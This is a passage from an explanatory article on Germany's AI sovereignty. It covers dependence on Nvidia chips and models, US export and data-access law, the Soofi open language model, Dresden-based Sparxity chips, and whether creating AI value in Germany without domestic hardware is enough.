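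German companies are also beginning to depend on Nvidia for models. SAP is working with Nvidia's Nemotron language models, and Siemens and Porsche use its Cosmos tools to produce training data, as Briski reported in October. These models are open, so a company can keep using one it has downloaded, but Nvidia decides whether to publish the next one.

### What American law could reach

American export law still applies to certain goods after they leave the country. It also covers many chips made abroad, including those that Taiwanese factories make for Nvidia with American technology. The US government can therefore require a licence to sell such chips to Germany, resell them, or provide support and updates for them.

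A ban would most immediately threaten the Munich centre's expansion. Telekom could not simply switch suppliers, because no European company makes anything comparable to the B300 chips. The operators own the chips already installed, and Nvidia denies that its products contain a remote off switch. The centre would keep running, but after about five years its customers would be using hardware two or three generations behind that of their American competitors.

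Models that run on American servers are more vulnerable to American export orders. A factory that had built its maintenance assistant on one of the two Anthropic models that went offline after the export order of June 2026 would have lost the assistant almost immediately. It could have kept using the assistant if it had built it on an open-weight model running in Munich.

Telekom would also have trouble ignoring an American order about chips it already has. It owns most of T-Mobile US and earns more than half its revenue in the United States, so it has far more to lose there than in Tucherpark. A smaller German operator without American business might be harder to pressure.

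#### Access to data

Data-access law works differently, because it depends on who controls the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, even if the data is in Germany. Three cases at Munich show the difference:

- **Nvidia** made the chips but does not run the centre. It normally holds no customer data there, so an order to Nvidia would produce little unless a customer had sent it files for technical support.
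- **Perplexity** is an American company. It would still control its German users' data on servers in Munich, so an American court could demand it. The German location would not prevent this.
- **Telekom** is a German company, and its American subsidiary does not control the data in Munich. American authorities could argue that Telekom's business in the United States puts the parent company within their reach too. They would face a much harder legal fight than with an American cloud provider, but the risk is not zero.

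The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the transfer of personal data on the orders of foreign courts, and its Data Act requires cloud providers to protect other data, such as machine records, against unlawful access by foreign governments. A provider that receives an American order for such data may therefore have to break either American or European law. Customers can reduce the risk of disclosure by encrypting stored data and keeping the keys themselves, though the data usually has to be readable while a model trains on it.

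A machine builder worried about its process data is therefore better off choosing Telekom's data centre in Munich over an American company's in Frankfurt. The benefit comes more from Telekom's control of the data than from the German location that its advertising emphasises.

### Soofi, the German-led language model

Soofi (Sovereign Open-Source Foundation Models) is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI models. Seven research institutions and two start-ups are developing an open model with around 100 billion parameters, for European languages and for use in business and administration. They were still training it in Munich in November 2026.

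The computing that such a model needs is within Germany's means. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on an assumed 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One group of 512 B200 chips, running at 40% of its 16-bit rating, would need about five months. At €4 per chip-hour, the final training run would cost around €7.4 million, excluding failed attempts and salaries. The actual cost could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on the model's design and the amount of text.

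The frontier run estimated earlier would cost about 230 times as much, so Soofi is unlikely to match the strongest American models. It could still be useful, because a model that reliably reads German maintenance manuals would help many factories. Soofi's 100 billion parameters would fit on a single eight-chip server, so a company could run the model on its own premises and nobody could withdraw it.

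But Soofi will compete with free models from larger developers, including Nvidia's. If one of those handles German manuals better, most companies will choose it. Soofi would still be useful as insurance and as training for German researchers, but that is a more modest purpose than the sovereignty in its name. It also trains on Nvidia's chips, so it still depends on American hardware.

### Chips from Dresden

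The federal digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced in November that the Munich centre would also use chips from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. He gave no number, date or type of chip. Sparxity was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, when it also announced a system for the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Sparxity (2026) put the system's value at several million dollars.

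Sparxity's current chip, SpiNNaker2, imitates some features of the brain and has 152 small processor cores. The company says it has built 70,000 chips, installed 12 racks and won 30 customers (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). This German alternative still uses foreign technology, since its cores are designs from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner.

Sparxity's main idea is to skip unnecessary calculations. Many of the numbers inside a neural network are zero at any given moment, and multiplying by zero is wasted effort. The company is developing new chips that it hopes will run "ultra-sparse" models up to 44 times faster, as reported in Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026). If a chip skips a share s of the calculations and does the rest at the same speed, the greatest possible gain is:

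speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Skipping half the calculations makes the chip twice as fast, so a 44-fold gain from skipping alone requires a model in which almost 98% of them are unnecessary. Developers would have to design and train models specially for this, probably using Nvidia's chips for the training. Sparxity could become useful for running small models cheaply, for example to watch a vibration sensor whose signal rarely changes. It can't replace the B200s on which Soofi and Agile Robots train.

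The company is also small. Its total funding is $90M, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*. That is less than half of what Telekom is spending on the Munich expansion alone. For the next few years, Sparxity's presence there will show that German chips can run in a commercial data centre, but it will hardly change who supplies the computing power.

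### Is it enough to create the value in Germany?

Supporters of the strategy can answer that Germany can create value with AI, as Höttges demands, without its own chips. Its companies can use imported hardware, just as a German carmaker can earn money selling cars with Korean batteries.

This reply works well for manufacturers. Training a fault detector costs around €11,000 in chip time by the estimate used earlier. If the detector saves a factory €100,000 a year, the factory keeps nearly all the benefit, even if Nvidia receives all the money spent on chip time. The reply works less well for Telekom, because a company that rents out computing power spends much of its income on chips. Germany therefore keeps less of the value from selling GPU hours than from applying AI to machinery such as pumps.

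A cheap part can stop production of an expensive product, as German carmakers feared when China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. The risk depends on how long a company can operate without its supplier. A factory that runs an inspection model on its own computer could continue for years without new chips, but a robot maker that has to retrain a large model every few months could not.

Wildberger warned in September of Germany's growing dependence on American AI companies, according to *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026). Three weeks later, two other ministries signed the declaration with Nvidia. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026) reported that Nvidia said it had already invested almost $1 billion in Germany. This investment makes Nvidia a more committed partner and also makes it harder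 to replace.

Shortly before the plan was announced, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* that the cooperation was sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications, which is close to Krüger's view. A partnership that helps German firms build such applications could succeed economically and still leave the country more dependent on Nvidia.

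Terms that the two sides have not published will largely determine how dependent Germany becomes on Nvidia. Hintze's *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* listed the main gaps: how the planned money will be divided among the participants, who will own the models, and which promises are legally binding. If German firms own the trained models and can run them on any maker's chips, they can change suppliers later, though switching would cost money. If the models work well only with Nvidia's software, German companies will have contributed their factory data to a product that ties them more closely to Nvidia.
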